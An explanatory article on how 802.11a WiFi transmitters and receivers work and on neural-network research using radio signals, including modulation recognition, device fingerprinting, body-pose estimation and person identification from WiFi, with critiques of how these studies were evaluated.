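# Deep-learning decoding of WiFi and other radio signals, and what it shows about the data models can use

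## How a WiFi packet carries bits, and how an ordinary receiver recovers them

Deep-learning decoding of radio signals uses trained neural networks for tasks that engineers have traditionally handled with hand-designed signal processing, such as identifying a signal, undoing the distortion it picked up in the air and recovering its bits. Researchers began training networks on raw radio samples in 2016. Since about 2023, some have also given radio signals to language models, either by using a trained encoder to convert the samples into a form the model accepts or by having the model write and run its own analysis programs.

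WiFi is convenient for studying this because its signal format is fully public. Anyone can check a network's output against what the sender transmitted and what an ordinary receiver recovers from the same recording. The running example here is 802.11a, a 5 GHz standard from IEEE (1999), the engineering association behind the 802.11 family. Its top rate of 54 Mbit/s is slow by today's measure. Later versions such as 802.11ax (WiFi 6) add wider channels, more antennas and denser signalling but keep the same basic design.

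### What a receiver records

A transmitter sends information by changing the amplitude and phase of a radio wave. The receiver multiplies the incoming wave by a reference wave of the same frequency and, separately, by that reference shifted a quarter of a cycle. Filtering leaves two slowly varying voltages, the in-phase part I and the quadrature part Q. Engineers write the pair as one complex number, I + jQ, where j is the square root of −1. The number's length gives the amplitude and its angle gives the phase. An 802.11a receiver works with 20 million of these complex numbers, called IQ samples, per second.

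A recording is a long list of I and Q values. *OpenOFDM* (Shi, 2017) is an open-source hardware design for a WiFi decoder, and the sample file in its *Overview* consists of 16-bit integers in the order I, Q, I, Q. At that precision, one second of a WiFi channel takes up 80 megabytes. Nothing in the file marks where a packet starts.

The received signal always differs somewhat from the transmitted one. The wave reaches the receiver directly and also by reflecting off walls and furniture, so the receiver picks up several overlapping copies with different delays. Engineers use the word "channel" for everything the air and the hardware do to the signal on the way. If a transmitter sent 20 million symbols per second one after another, each would last 50 nanoseconds. Light travels 15 metres in that time, so an echo whose path was more than 15 metres longer than the direct one would arrive during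 later symbols.

Orthogonal frequency-division multiplexing (OFDM) gets around this by sending many slow streams in parallel. 802.11a divides its 20 MHz channel into 64 subcarriers, 312.5 kHz apart, and uses 52 of them. Each carries one complex number, held constant for 3.2 microseconds. In that time, subcarrier number k completes exactly k cycles. Waves that complete different whole numbers of cycles have zero correlation over the full interval, so the receiver can separate the subcarriers even though they overlap in frequency.

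An echo of a steady wave is the same wave with a different amplitude and phase, and so is the sum of any number of echoes. The whole channel thus reduces to one complex gain per subcarrier plus noise. DSP Illustrations' *OFDM Channel Estimation* writes this as

Y[k] = H[k] X[k] + N[k]

where X[k] is the number sent on subcarrier k, H[k] the gain, N[k] the noise and Y[k] the number received.

Gains can differ widely across one WiFi channel. For example, an echo of strength 0.8 might travel 60 metres further than a direct path of strength 1, arriving 0.2 microseconds, or four samples, later. On subcarrier 16 the two copies arrive in phase and add up to 1.8. On subcarrier 8 they arrive out of phase and leave only 0.2, so the received power there is 81 times lower. Subcarriers 7 and 9 also have low gains, about 0.4, because this kind of fade affects neighbouring subcarriers together.

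The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), signal power divided by noise power, is the usual measure of the quality of a subcarrier or a whole link. Engineers quote it in decibels (dB), ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio, so 10 dB means ten times as much signal power as noise power and 3 dB means about twice as much. In the two-path example, subcarrier 8's SNR is 19 dB lower than subcarrier 16's.

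### The transmitter

*Annex E proposed text* (Kaitz and Chayat, 1999) follows one packet through every step of an 802.11a transmitter, as an example for people building the equipment. The message is the opening of Schiller's "Ode to Joy" in English, which is 72 characters long. A 24-byte header before it and a 4-byte checksum after it bring the total to 100 bytes, or 800 bits, to be sent at 36 Mbit/s.

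The transmitter puts 16 zeros before the message (the service field) and six zeros after it (the tail). It then pads the result to fill a whole number of OFDM symbols, the blocks in which all subcarriers change together. At 36 Mbit/s, one symbol holds 144 data bits, so padding brings the 822 bits to 864, which fill six symbols.

**Scrambling.** The transmitter combines the data with a pattern that repeats every 127 bits, using exclusive-or (1 if two bits differ, 0 if they match). A seven-bit shift register generates the pattern, in which each new bit is the exclusive-or of the bits seven and four places earlier. In *The ZRL High-Speed Wireless LAN Testbed* (2004), Furrer, Jelitto and colleagues, who built three working 802.11a stations at IBM's Zurich laboratory, give two reasons for scrambling. It breaks up long runs of identical bits, and it lets the transmitter resend a failed packet as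 a different bit pattern by starting the register from another state.

**Convolutional coding.** The transmitter next adds redundancy so that the receiver can correct errors. The encoder holds the current data bit and the six before it. For each data bit that enters, it outputs two coded bits, each the parity of a different set of five of those seven. Each data bit therefore affects ten coded bits within a stretch of fourteen, and losing one or two of them does little harm. Doubling the number of bits is wasteful on a good link, so at higher rates the transmitter deletes some coded bits in a fixed pattern, a step called puncturing. At 36 Mbit/s it drops two of every six. This raises the code rate (data bits divided by transmitted bits) from 1/2 to 3/4, and the 864 data bits of the example become 1,152 coded bits, or 192 per symbol.

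**Interleaving.** A convolutional code corrects scattered errors better than bursts, which occur when a fade weakens neighbouring subcarriers. The transmitter therefore shuffles the 192 coded bits within each symbol. In the example, adjacent coded bits 16 and 17 move to positions 1 and 12, three subcarriers apart. How much the shuffling helps depends on how far the echoes are spread in time. In *Optimization of the OFDM Interleaving Scheme*, van Nee (1998) simulated several patterns and measured the packet error rate (PER), the share of packets received wrongly. With echoes spread over 200 nanoseconds, a shuffle with 16 rows needed over 1 dB less power (about a fifth less) than the draft standard's 8 rows to reach a PER near 1%. At 50 nanoseconds or less, the choice made hardly any difference because the subcarriers fade more nearly together.

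**Mapping to points.** The transmitter next converts each group of bits into a complex number. In quadrature amplitude modulation (QAM), each group selects one of a fixed set of points in the complex plane. 16-QAM has four levels on each axis, −3, −1, +1 and +3, which gives 16 points and four bits per point. The levels are divided by the square root of 10 so that the average power is 1. In the example, the first four interleaved bits, 0110, become −0.316 + 0.949j on subcarrier −26. Adjacent levels have labels that differ in only one bit, so a small shift from noise usually corrupts at most one bit. At low rates the transmitter uses only two points (BPSK, one bit) or four (QPSK, two bits).

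Of the 52 subcarriers in use, 48 carry data this way. The other four carry pilots, symbols whose values the standard fixes so that the receiver can measure how the channel changed them.

**Inverse Fourier transform and cyclic prefix.** The transmitter now has 64 complex numbers, one per subcarrier, with zeros for the unused subcarriers. An inverse Fourier transform adds up the 64 corresponding waves to give 64 samples in time. The transmitter then copies the last 16 samples to the front. This cyclic prefix lasts 0.8 microseconds, so echoes of the previous symbol that travel up to 240 metres farther than the direct signal end before the original 64 samples begin. Because the prefix is a copy of the symbol's end, each wave continues from it into those samples without a break. Without the prefix, the formula of one gain per subcarrier would fail. The finished symbol has 80 samples and lasts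 4 microseconds.

A packet begins with a preamble, 16 microseconds of signal that the receiver already knows. The first half repeats a 16-sample pattern ten times. The second half is a 32-sample guard interval followed by two copies of a 64-sample pattern. After the preamble comes a symbol called SIGNAL, which holds the packet's length and data rate. IEEE requires the most robust setting for this symbol, BPSK at code rate 1/2, because a receiver needs both values to decode the rest of the packet.

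The whole "Ode to Joy" packet is 880 samples long and lasts 44 microseconds, of which the data symbols take 24. Because of this overhead, the short packet carries its 800 bits at about 18 Mbit/s, compared with the nominal rate of 36 Mbit/s.

The top rate of the standard follows from the same arithmetic. 64-QAM carries six bits per point, so 48 data subcarriers carry 288 coded bits per symbol. At code rate 3/4 that leaves 216 data bits, and 216 bits every 4 microseconds is 54 Mbit/s. Edfors, Molisch and Tufvesson, in *Slides for “Wireless Communications”*, list all eight combinations:

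| Rate (Mbit/s) | Modulation | Code rate | Coded bits per symbol | Data bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | BPSK | 1/2 | 48 | 24 |
| 9 | BPSK | 3/4 | 48 | 36 |
| 12 | QPSK | 1/2 | 96 | 48 |
| 18 | QPSK | 3/4 | 96 | 72 |
| 24 | 16-QAM | 1/2 | 192 | 96 |
| 36 | 16-QAM | 3/4 | 192 | 144 |
| 48 | 64-QAM | 2/3 | 288 | 192 |
| 54 | 64-QAM | 3/4 | 288 | 216 |

### The receiver: finding and straightening the packet

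Before the receiver can undo all this, it has to find the packet. *An IEEE 802.11a/g/p OFDM Receiver for GNU Radio*, by Bloessl, Segata and colleagues, describes a complete software receiver that runs on an ordinary desktop computer and uses a typical detection method. The preamble begins with a pattern that repeats every 16 samples, so the program multiplies each sample by the complex conjugate of the one 16 places later and sums the products over a sliding window of 48. During the preamble the products have nearly the same phase and add up, whereas in noise their phases vary and they mostly cancel. The program divides the sum by the average power, so that signal strength doesn't affect the result, and reports a packet when three results in a row pass a threshold.

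The same products also reveal a frequency mismatch between the oscillators that generate the reference waves in the transmitter and the receiver, which never agree exactly. A difference of 100 kHz, or 20 parts per million at 5 GHz, makes the received samples rotate steadily in the complex plane, by 29 degrees every 16 samples and by 144 degrees over one symbol. Without correction, the subcarriers would interfere with one another and the points would rotate into one another's positions. Samples 16 places apart in the preamble should be identical, so the receiver divides the angle between them by 16 to get the rotation per sample, then removes this rotation from all later samples. OpenOFDM's *Frequency Offset Correction* describes a finer estimate from the two long patterns, which lie 64 samples apart and so show a small rotation more clearly.

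Next the receiver must find the exact sample at which each symbol begins. It slides a stored copy of the 64-sample pattern along the recording and looks for the two places where the match is best. The match peaks at these places are one sample wide. OpenOFDM's *Symbol Alignment* explains that the full comparison takes 64 complex multiplications per sample, too many for a small chip, and that the first 16 samples of the pattern are enough to give two usable peaks. The receiver then cuts the stream into blocks of 80 samples, discards each block's 16-sample prefix, and takes the Fourier transform of the remaining 64, which gives one complex number per subcarrier.

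Those numbers are still multiplied by the channel's gain. The standard fixes which subcarriers send +1 and which send −1 in the long preamble, so dividing each received value by the sent one gives an estimate of H[k]. OpenOFDM's *Sub-carrier Equalization and Pilot Correction* averages the two copies to reduce the noise and then divides every later symbol by the result. This division is called equalisation. The list of estimated gains is called channel state information, and it is also used to learn about the people and objects in a room.

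One subcarrier is enough to see how it works. Let its gain be h = 0.5 + 0.5j, which shrinks a number to 0.707 of its length and turns it by 45 degrees. The transmitter sends the training symbol 1, and 0.5 + 0.5j arrives. The receiver now has its estimate of h. Then the transmitter sends the QPSK point (1 + j)/√2, or 0.707 + 0.707j, which stands for the bits 1 and 1. What arrives is

(0.5 + 0.5j) × (0.707 + 0.707j) = 0.707j.

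In QPSK the sign of the real part gives the first bit and the sign of the imaginary part gives the second. The real part of 0.707j is zero, so without equalisation the receiver would have to guess the first bit, even though the example has no noise. Dividing by h gives 0.707j / (0.5 + 0.5j) = 0.707 + 0.707j, the point the transmitter sent.

A good channel estimate matters more as the constellation points get closer together. Bloessl and colleagues assumed that subcarrier amplitude followed one fixed curve across the channel instead of measuring it properly. They found that the real curve varied between transmitters, so they had to restrict their receiver to BPSK and QPSK, where amplitude carries no information.

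The receiver measures the channel only once, during the preamble, and some rotation of the points always remains. An error of 1 kHz in the frequency correction turns the points by another 1.4 degrees with each symbol, which is harmless at first but adds up to 144 degrees after a hundred symbols. To correct the rotation, the receiver compares the four pilots in each symbol with their prescribed values, computes their common rotation and turns the 48 data points back by the same angle.

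### The receiver: from points to bits

Now suppose this subcarrier also has noise with an average power of 0.25. The signal arrives with power 0.5, so the SNR is 2, or 3 dB. If the noise on this symbol is −0.5 − 0.3j, the receiver gets −0.5 + 0.407j, divides by h and obtains −0.093 + 0.907j. Because the subcarrier is weak, equalising it amplifies the noise along with the signal, so the division restores the signal to full size but also doubles the noise power.

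A hard decision takes the nearest QPSK point and reads off the bits 0 and 1, but the first bit is wrong. It also discards the fact that the real part was almost exactly on the boundary while the imaginary part was far from it.

A soft bit keeps that fact. It is a log-likelihood ratio, the natural logarithm of how much more probable the received value would be if the bit were 1 than if it were 0. For QPSK with Gaussian noise of average power N₀ (before equalisation) it works out to

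L = 4 × 0.707 × |h|² × z / N₀

where z is the real or the imaginary part of the equalised value. In the example this is 5.66 z. The first soft bit is −0.53, odds of 1.7 to 1 in favour of a 0. The second is +5.13, odds of about 170 to 1 in favour of a 1. The first decision was little better than a guess, and the number shows it. The factor |h|² also means that a badly faded subcarrier produces soft bits close to zero and so has little influence on what follows.

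A simple example shows why soft bits help. Suppose a sender repeats each bit three times, and the three soft values received for one bit are −0.5, −0.4 and +5.1. Hard decisions turn these into 0, 0 and 1, so a majority vote picks 0. But the soft values are log-likelihood ratios, so if the noise on the three copies is independent, they can be added. The sum is +4.2, or odds of about 67 to 1 for a 1, because the third copy is much more certain than the other two.

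The real receiver does the same on a larger scale. It puts the soft bits back into their original order, which spreads the weak ones from a faded group of subcarriers among strong ones. Where the transmitter deleted coded bits, the receiver inserts zeros, meaning no evidence either way. It then runs the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most probable input to a convolutional encoder. The encoder's output depends on the current bit and the six before it, so its memory is always in one of 64 states. The algorithm steps through the packet and, for each state, compares the two histories that could have led there, scores them by how well their coded bits agree with the soft bits, and keeps the better one. The number of candidates therefore stays at 64 however long the packet is. The six tail bits force the encoder back to state zero, so at the end only the candidate for that state remains.

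Descrambling is easier because the message began with a service field of zeros, and scrambling zeros produces the scrambling pattern itself. In the "Ode to Joy" packet, the first seven decoded bits are 0110110. These seven bits determine the state of the register, so the receiver can generate the rest of the pattern and remove it.

Last, the receiver computes the checksum over the header and message and compares it with the four bytes at the end. If they differ, it discards the packet. The packet error rate is a strict measure because one wrong bit is enough to lose a packet. Most packets can fail even when the bit error rate (BER), the share of bits received wrongly, is low. If errors are independent, a packet of 800 bits survives with probability (1 − BER)⁸⁰⁰, so a BER of one in a thousand loses 55% of packets and a BER of one in a hundred thousand loses 0.8%. Errors that remain after Viterbi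 decoding come in bursts, so the true loss is somewhat smaller for a given BER. The BER alone therefore doesn't determine how many packets a receiver would deliver.

The receiver has to complete all of these steps as fast as symbols arrive, which is one every 4 microseconds. The Fourier transform in the IBM prototype took 5.2 microseconds, so Furrer and colleagues ran two of them in parallel. Any replacement for these steps, including the neural networks that researchers have since trained for the purpose, must also keep up with the symbols to work in a live link, though not to analyse a stored recording.

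### Decoding is not decryption

A receiver can get every bit of a packet right and still be unable to read the message, because the message may be encrypted. Almost all of the steps above follow public rules, and scrambling hides nothing because any receiver can work out the pattern from the packet itself. Encryption, by contrast, depends on a secret key, and it happens before the packet reaches the radio part of the transmitter. On a network with WPA2 or WPA3, the security schemes in common use, the body of an ordinary data packet is ciphertext, and ciphertext is all that even a perfect decoder can recover from it. Better signal processing or a better neural network does not help, because a sound cipher's output looks like random bits to anyone without the key.

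Encryption still leaves a good deal readable. Every data packet has an unencrypted header with its type, a duration, a sequence number and the hardware addresses of the devices involved, because stations need these to route packets and share the channel. In the example, the first address is the six bytes 00 60 08 cd 37 a6. Access points also broadcast beacons several times a second, with the network's name and the rates it supports. These beacons are normally unencrypted, as are the short control packets that stations use to reserve the channel. WPA3 requires protection for some management packets, such as the order to disconnect, but leaves beacons readable by anyone. Bloessl and colleagues report that their receiver picked up beacons, data packets and requests to send from a network between two laptops.

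In later sections, "decoding WiFi" means recovering the transmitted bits. This is equally hard whether the bits encode a poem or ciphertext, though an eavesdropper learns much less from ciphertext.

### Training a network on received samples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Nearly every network in this field learned its weights by supervised training, which uses examples that each pair an input with the correct output, called the label. For a decoder, the input might be the 80 IQ samples of one symbol, with I and Q as separate real numbers, and the label might be the 192 coded bits that the transmitter put into that symbol. Researchers can also train a network to do a different part of the receiver's work. For instance, they can give it points that an ordinary receiver has already equalised, which leaves it less to learn.

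Labels of this kind take little work to obtain, because whoever generates a radio signal already has the bits, whereas people have to label photographs by hand. A simulator can produce millions of packets with random contents, pass them through random channels and store the transmitted bits with the received signals. With real equipment, a researcher can transmit known packets and record what arrives, or collect other people's packets, decode them with an ordinary receiver and keep those whose checksums pass.

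For each bit, the network outputs a probability p that the bit is 1. A loss function measures the gap between this output and the label as a single number. The usual loss for bits is cross-entropy, which is −ln p if the true bit is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. The two soft bits from the noisy example correspond to p = 0.37 and p = 0.994, and both true bits were 1, so the losses are 0.99 and 0.006. The loss is much larger for a confident wrong answer than for a hesitant one. The training program computes how the average loss would change with each weight, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

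Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones, and a probability p converts into a soft bit by L = ln(p / (1 − p)). A Viterbi decoder can therefore use a well-trained network's output directly. Unlike the QPSK formula above, the network does not rely on the noise being Gaussian or the channel estimate being exact, provided the training examples contain the imperfections that occur in use.

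That last condition is also the main risk. Researchers test a network on examples kept out of training, and the result depends on how much those examples differ from the training examples. If the test packets come from the same transmitter in the same room, a low error rate may not carry over to another building. Repeated contents can also make the result misleading. Beacons from one access point are nearly identical, so a network trained on thousands of them could score well by reproducing the usual beacon, whatever samples it received. Using packets with random contents prevents this.

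## Reading a signal's type, sender and surroundings without decoding it (2016 onward)

The first researchers to train networks on raw IQ samples did not try to decode the payload. Besides the message, a received signal depends on the transmission format, small flaws in the transmitter's hardware, and the walls, furniture and people along the way. An ordinary WiFi receiver reads the format from the SIGNAL symbol and uses equalisation to remove most of the effects of the hardware and surroundings. A network can instead be trained to recognise any of these factors without decoding the message.

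### Signal type

Modulation recognition means working out from the signal alone how a transmitter encodes information, for example whether it uses QPSK or 16-QAM. WiFi receivers don't need to do this, but it is useful to a radio that shares a frequency band with unknown transmitters, because the radio has to identify them before it can avoid interfering with them. Engineers usually computed statistics that experts had designed to distinguish modulations, then passed these to a simple classifier.

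In *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) gave the samples themselves, instead of statistics computed from them, to a convolutional network, whose early layers slide small filters along the input. Each input was a stretch of 128 IQ samples, arranged as one row of I values and one row of Q values, which lasted about 128 microseconds and contained 8 to 16 symbols. The output was a probability for each of 11 modulations, eight digital (including BPSK, QPSK, 16-QAM and 64-QAM) and three analogue (one kind of FM and two of AM).

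The best version had four layers. The first applied 256 filters, each three samples long, to I and Q separately. The second applied 80 filters that covered I and Q together. A layer of 256 units then combined the results, and the last layer produced the 11 probabilities. Radio engineers already knew the idea behind this design. An 802.11a receiver slides one stored template along the signal to find the long preamble, and O'Shea and colleagues expected the network to learn many such templates.

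For comparison, they computed 32 hand-designed statistics from the same signals and trained five other classifiers on them. At low SNR, the convolutional network matched the accuracy of the best of these with a signal 2.5 to 5 dB weaker. In open space, tolerating a signal 3 dB weaker doubles the area a listening station covers. The advantage disappeared above an SNR of 5 dB. *Wireless Interference Identification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), which adapted the network to identify interfering signals from their spectra, also describes most of the classifiers as comparable at high SNR.

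The comparison at each SNR is safer to rely on than the headline accuracy. O'Shea and colleagues report about 87.4% accuracy across all test signals, which were spread evenly over SNRs from −20 to +20 dB. But they also report that all four classifiers they compared scored around 50%, give or take 20 points, at −6 dB. Accuracy must fall further towards chance (9%) at lower SNRs, which make up a third of the range, so an average of 87.4% would be hard to reach even with a perfect score at all other SNRs.

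All the signals came from a simulator. O'Shea and colleagues argued that this matters less in radio than in other fields, because real transmitters also generate their signals by a fixed procedure and engineers understand the channel's effects fairly well. They modulated real speech and text, then added echoes, oscillator and clock drift, and noise. They published the dataset, hoping it would become a benchmark.

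The paper's own description reveals some faults in that benchmark. Each long signal is cut into windows of 128 samples that start 64 samples apart, so neighbouring windows share half their samples. Unless neighbours stay on the same side of the train-test split, part of the test set also appears in the training set. Some labels are also impossible to recover, because the FM transmitter and one of the AM transmitters both send only a bare tone during pauses in speech.

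At an SNR of 18 dB the network also mistook some 8PSK signals for QPSK. 8PSK uses eight points on a circle, and every second point belongs to a QPSK constellation, so O'Shea and colleagues suggest that an 8PSK signal may by chance use only those four points. With random bits, however, this should happen in only one in 128 windows of 8 symbols and one in 32,768 windows of 16. Uncorrected echoes and rotation seem a likelier cause of most of these errors. That would fit the findings of West and O'Shea in *Deep Architectures for Modulation Recognition* (2017). They concluded that network depth was not the limit and recommended work on learned synchronisation and equalisation. Researchers have since tried language models on modulation recognition too, and a later section covers the results.

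### Telling one transmitter from another

Two WiFi devices that send the same packet produce slightly different waveforms. *Division-based Receiver-agnostic RFF Identification in WiFi Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual causes. A transmitter may add a small constant voltage to I or Q, or amplify one slightly more than the other. Its filter may pass some frequencies more strongly than others, and its power amplifier distorts the strongest peaks. These flaws are normally too small to spoil reception, but they recur from packet to packet, so a neural network can learn them as a fingerprint of the device.

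Recognizing a device by its hardware flaws is attractive mainly for security. Anyone can program a device to send another device's hardware address, but copying the flaws of the other device's amplifier is much harder. The frequency mismatch between transmitter and receiver could also serve as a fingerprint, and every receiver already measures it, but it drifts over time and with the temperature of the crystal that sets the frequency.

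A receiver never observes the transmitter's flaws on their own. To a good approximation, the gain it measures on subcarrier k is a product,

H[k] = T[k] × A[k] × R[k]

where T[k] comes from the transmitter's hardware, A[k] from the air and R[k] from the receiver's own hardware. Moving the transmitter to another desk changes A, and replacing the receiver changes R. If every training recording comes from one receiver in one place, the network has no way to tell which part of the pattern belongs to the transmitter, and its accuracy falls when either of the other factors changes. Yang and colleagues compare 18 earlier methods for handling a change of receiver. Of these, 15 needed training recordings from several receivers, a fresh calibration for each new receiver, or both.

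Their own method gets rid of A and R by division. Many packets in versions after 802.11a contain a second long training field shortly after the original one. The air and the receiver should affect both fields in nearly the same way, so dividing one set of gains by the other leaves

H₂[k] / H₁[k] = T₂[k] / T₁[k]

which depends only on the transmitter. This works only if the transmitter distorts the two fields differently, which Yang and colleagues assume. Earlier researchers had divided the short training pattern by the long one, but the short pattern occupies only 12 subcarriers. The new method gets a value from 52.

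Yang and colleagues tested ten devices at a time, drawn from a pool of 14, with five software radios as receivers. Over the air in a crowded office, the method's best accuracy was 94.91% with different receivers for training and testing. When they connected the devices to the receivers by cable, a variant that divides by the signal of a reference device had a best accuracy of 98.47%. In a corridor with people walking past, accuracy stayed above 75% after a change of receiver. Accuracy also fell when the training and test recordings came from different settings, because the division does not completely remove the effects of the channel. A competing method did better when trained on recordings from four receivers.

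The choice of devices also makes the test easier than it looks. In the over-the-air experiments, three of the ten devices were the same router model, and the other seven were all different models. The network often mistook one of these three for another, so much of its accuracy may come from telling models apart, whereas a security system has to distinguish units of the same model. The network also confused two devices of different models, because each distorted its two training fields in much the same way, and dividing one by the other left mostly noise. An authentication system must also reject devices it has never encountered, but the experiment didn't test this because every device in the test had also been in the training set.

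### How a moving body changes the channel

WiFi sensing uses the effect of the surroundings on a signal, which interferes with fingerprinting. A person in a room reflects some of the signal, adding a path between transmitter and receiver. As the person moves, the length of this path changes, which changes the channel state information (CSI), the receiver's list of measured gains.

At 5 GHz the wavelength is about 6 cm. Suppose the direct path has strength 1 and the reflection off a person has strength 0.2. When the two arrive in phase, the gain is 1.2. If the person moves and the reflected path grows by 3 cm, the reflection arrives half a cycle later and the gain drops to 0.8. Someone walking at 1 metre per second can change the path length by up to 2 metres per second, which makes the gain rise and fall about 33 times per second. A receiver that measures the channel 100 times per second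 can record these changes.

As with any echo, the effect differs from one subcarrier to the next. Extra antennas add measurements along different paths. But each measurement depends on the whole room, unlike a pixel in a photograph, which corresponds to a particular place. The network therefore has to learn the geometry from examples. This approach is fragile because, by the same arithmetic, moving a router by 3 cm can change the gains as much as moving a person does.

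Researchers have used CSI to detect whether anyone is present, count people, recognise gestures and estimate breathing rates. In more ambitious projects, they try to recover the position of the whole body or identify the person.

### Body pose from WiFi

The best-known example is *DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023), first released at the end of 2022. Its system takes only CSI as input and estimates which point on the surface of a human body appears at each position in a camera's view. It used ordinary WiFi equipment with three transmitting and three receiving antennas, which gives nine antenna pairs. For each video frame, the network received five consecutive measurements of 30 subcarriers for every pair, split into amplitude and phase.

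The first part of the network turns these numbers into an array with the dimensions of a colour image. The second part is a modified version of DensePose, an existing network that finds people in photographs and maps their body surfaces. A camera filmed the room during the recordings, and Geng and colleagues used the output of image networks on the video as labels, so nobody labelled the data by hand. They also trained the WiFi network to match the internal features of an image network, which shortened training but didn't improve the final accuracy much.

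The dataset covered eight people, one to five at a time, in 16 arrangements of people, furniture and antennas, six in an office and ten in a classroom. The main measure was average precision, a score out of 100 for finding people and drawing correctly placed boxes around them. The WiFi network scored 43.5, against 84.7 for a network that used camera images. When a box had to overlap the correct one by only half, the scores were much closer, at 87.2 and 94.4. WiFi was good at finding roughly where people were but much worse at the details, especially limbs. The comparison favours the camera, because a closely related image network had produced the labels.

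These scores come from a random split, in which 80% of the samples from every arrangement went into the training set and the rest into the test set. The video ran at 20 frames per second, so a person walking at 1 metre per second moves 5 cm between frames. About 96% of test frames have at least one directly neighbouring frame in the training set, so a network could score well by memorising those neighbours.

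Work on other sensors suggests how much near-duplicates can matter. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) cut long recordings into windows of 700 samples and split the windows at random. When neighbouring windows started 100 samples apart instead of 2, precision fell by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that drop came from having fewer windows to train on, so the figure overstates the effect of the near-duplicates.

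Geng and colleagues also ran a harder test, training on 15 arrangements and testing on a new one. Average precision fell from 43.5 to 27.3. The image network's fell from 84.7 to 60.6, a smaller relative loss (28% against 37%). The researchers defend the easier test on the grounds that WiFi equipment usually stays in one place. That is reasonable for a home system, but it means someone has to collect training data in each home, in this case with a camera.

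### New rooms, new layouts and new people

Later work separated the effects of changing the person, the equipment and the room. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Coordinate Overfitting*, recorded 21 people performing 18 actions in three rooms, with several arrangements of the WiFi devices. They retrained two earlier systems, Person-in-WiFi 3D and DT-Pose, on this data and compared them with their own, PerceptAlign. The table gives the average distance in millimetres between the predicted and true positions of body joints.

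| Test condition | Person-in-WiFi 3D | DT-Pose | PerceptAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known room and device layout | 221.0 | 156.5 | 137.2 |
| New person | 266.7 | 260.5 | 145.3 |
| New device layout in the same room | 649.3 | 583.2 | 170.2 |
| New room and device layout | 717.2 | 571.1 | 181.5 |

The two older systems do somewhat worse with a new person. Moving the devices makes the systems useless, even in the same room, with average errors of more than half a metre. Changing the room as well adds little or no further error.

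Jia and colleagues explain this by a mismatch between the signal and the labels. The labels are joint positions that cameras record in coordinates fixed to the room, but the WiFi signal depends on where the person is relative to the devices. While the devices stay put, the network can memorise how the signal maps to room coordinates. When they move, that mapping is wrong. PerceptAlign therefore takes the device positions as an extra input, and a user measures them with two printed checkerboards and a few photographs. Without this input, the same network had an error of 729.5 mm in new rooms. When the positions it was given were off by a metre, it did about as badly in a new layout as the older systems. The improvement is large, but it depends on information that a passive eavesdropper or a casual user might not have.

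Hou and Ohtsuki (2026), in *RePos*, tried to do without such measurements. Their system predicts the body's posture and its position in the room with two separate networks, then adds the results. They trained it on three rooms from a public dataset and tested it on the fourth. The average error was 254 to 296 mm, depending on the set of activities, which was 10 to 21% lower than for earlier methods.

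Most of the remaining error was in position. Between the training rooms and the new one, people's average position shifted by 278 mm, but the average prediction shifted by only 13 mm. The network kept placing people where they had usually stood in the training rooms. Posture transferred much better. After Hou and Ohtsuki corrected for position, rotation and size, the error was about 100 mm, and all the methods they compared were close to that level. They also built a version that predicts everything at once. It had the best published result on a different dataset, recorded in a single environment, but was no more reliable than its predecessors in the new room. Rankings from a known room can therefore be a poor guide to which system will work elsewhere.

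Results also depend on the choice of test room. *WiFi-JEPA* (2026) held out each of three rooms in turn and found average joint errors of 248 mm in the office, 296 mm in the corridor and 428 mm in the classroom.

Classifiers can fail in a new environment even on simple tasks. *Validation of Practicality for CSI Sensing Utilizing Machine Learning* (2024) trained classifiers to distinguish sitting, standing and sleeping. Their accuracy fell from above 70% in the first environment to about 30% in a second, no better than the 33% expected from guessing.

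A gap in time between recordings also lowers accuracy. *Exposing the CSI* (2023) repeated an earlier study of activity recognition and did not reproduce its high accuracy on new people. It also tested the system on the same person in the same room at a later time, and found that accuracy was about as low as with a new person. So the gap between recordings may cause at least some of the loss that researchers attribute to a change of person.

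### Identifying people

The same question is harder to settle for systems that identify people, because researchers have often recorded each person in only one place. *WhoFi* (Avola, Emam and colleagues, 2025) used a public dataset of 14 people. Each had walked briefly through one test area 60 times, wearing a T-shirt, a T-shirt and coat, or a T-shirt, coat and backpack. Two ordinary routers provided the signal, and the dataset contains only the amplitude of the CSI. The network turns each walk into a list of numbers that serves as a signature. It is trained to produce similar signatures for the same person and different ones for different people.

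With a transformer (the type of network used in language models), the best match for a test recording belonged to the right person 95.5% of the time. With an older type of network that reads the sequence step by step, the figure was 77.7%. Guessing would give 7%.

The training set had 546 recordings and the test set 294, or 39 and 21 per person if the split was even. Avola and colleagues suggest that bones, organs and body composition leave a distinctive mark on the signal. The result fits that explanation, but it could also reflect differences in how people walked, or in the equipment and the room when each person was recorded. Testing the same 14 people in another room or on another day would help to separate these explanations.

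In *BFId*, Todt, Morsbach and Strufe (2025) ran a much larger experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), using data that is easier to intercept. A modern access point with several antennas can steer its signal towards a device, a technique called beamforming, but it needs to know the channel to that device. The access point sends known training fields, and the device uses them to measure the channel, compresses the result into a set of angles, and sends these back. This reply, called beamforming feedback, is unencrypted even on a network with a password.

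The study recorded 197 people, mostly young adults, and got usable feedback from 161 of them. Each person walked back and forth 20 times at a normal pace, for 40 walks, then walked at a faster pace, with a backpack, with a crate of bottles and through a turnstile. Four sets of antennas recorded from different positions. The network was deliberately simple, and its input was almost unprocessed feedback, with about 40 reports per walk. After training on a random 80% of the normal walks, it identified the person in 99.5% of the remaining normal walks.

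The same kind of network reached only 82.4% with CSI, which surprised Todt and colleagues because feedback is a compressed form of CSI. The comparison was not quite equal, because their CSI recordings used 53 subcarriers and gave 212 numbers per measurement, while the feedback gave 740. Compression may also have removed some noise. A more specialised network from an earlier study did better than theirs with the CSI.

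The number of people also matters. Only one of the 24 earlier identification studies they list tried to distinguish more than 50 people. They rebuilt three of the earlier systems and ran them on their own recordings. One, from 2016, had a reported accuracy of 88.9% on six people, but it reached 69.1% on groups of six in their recordings and did significantly worse on larger groups. Another still performed well on the full dataset.

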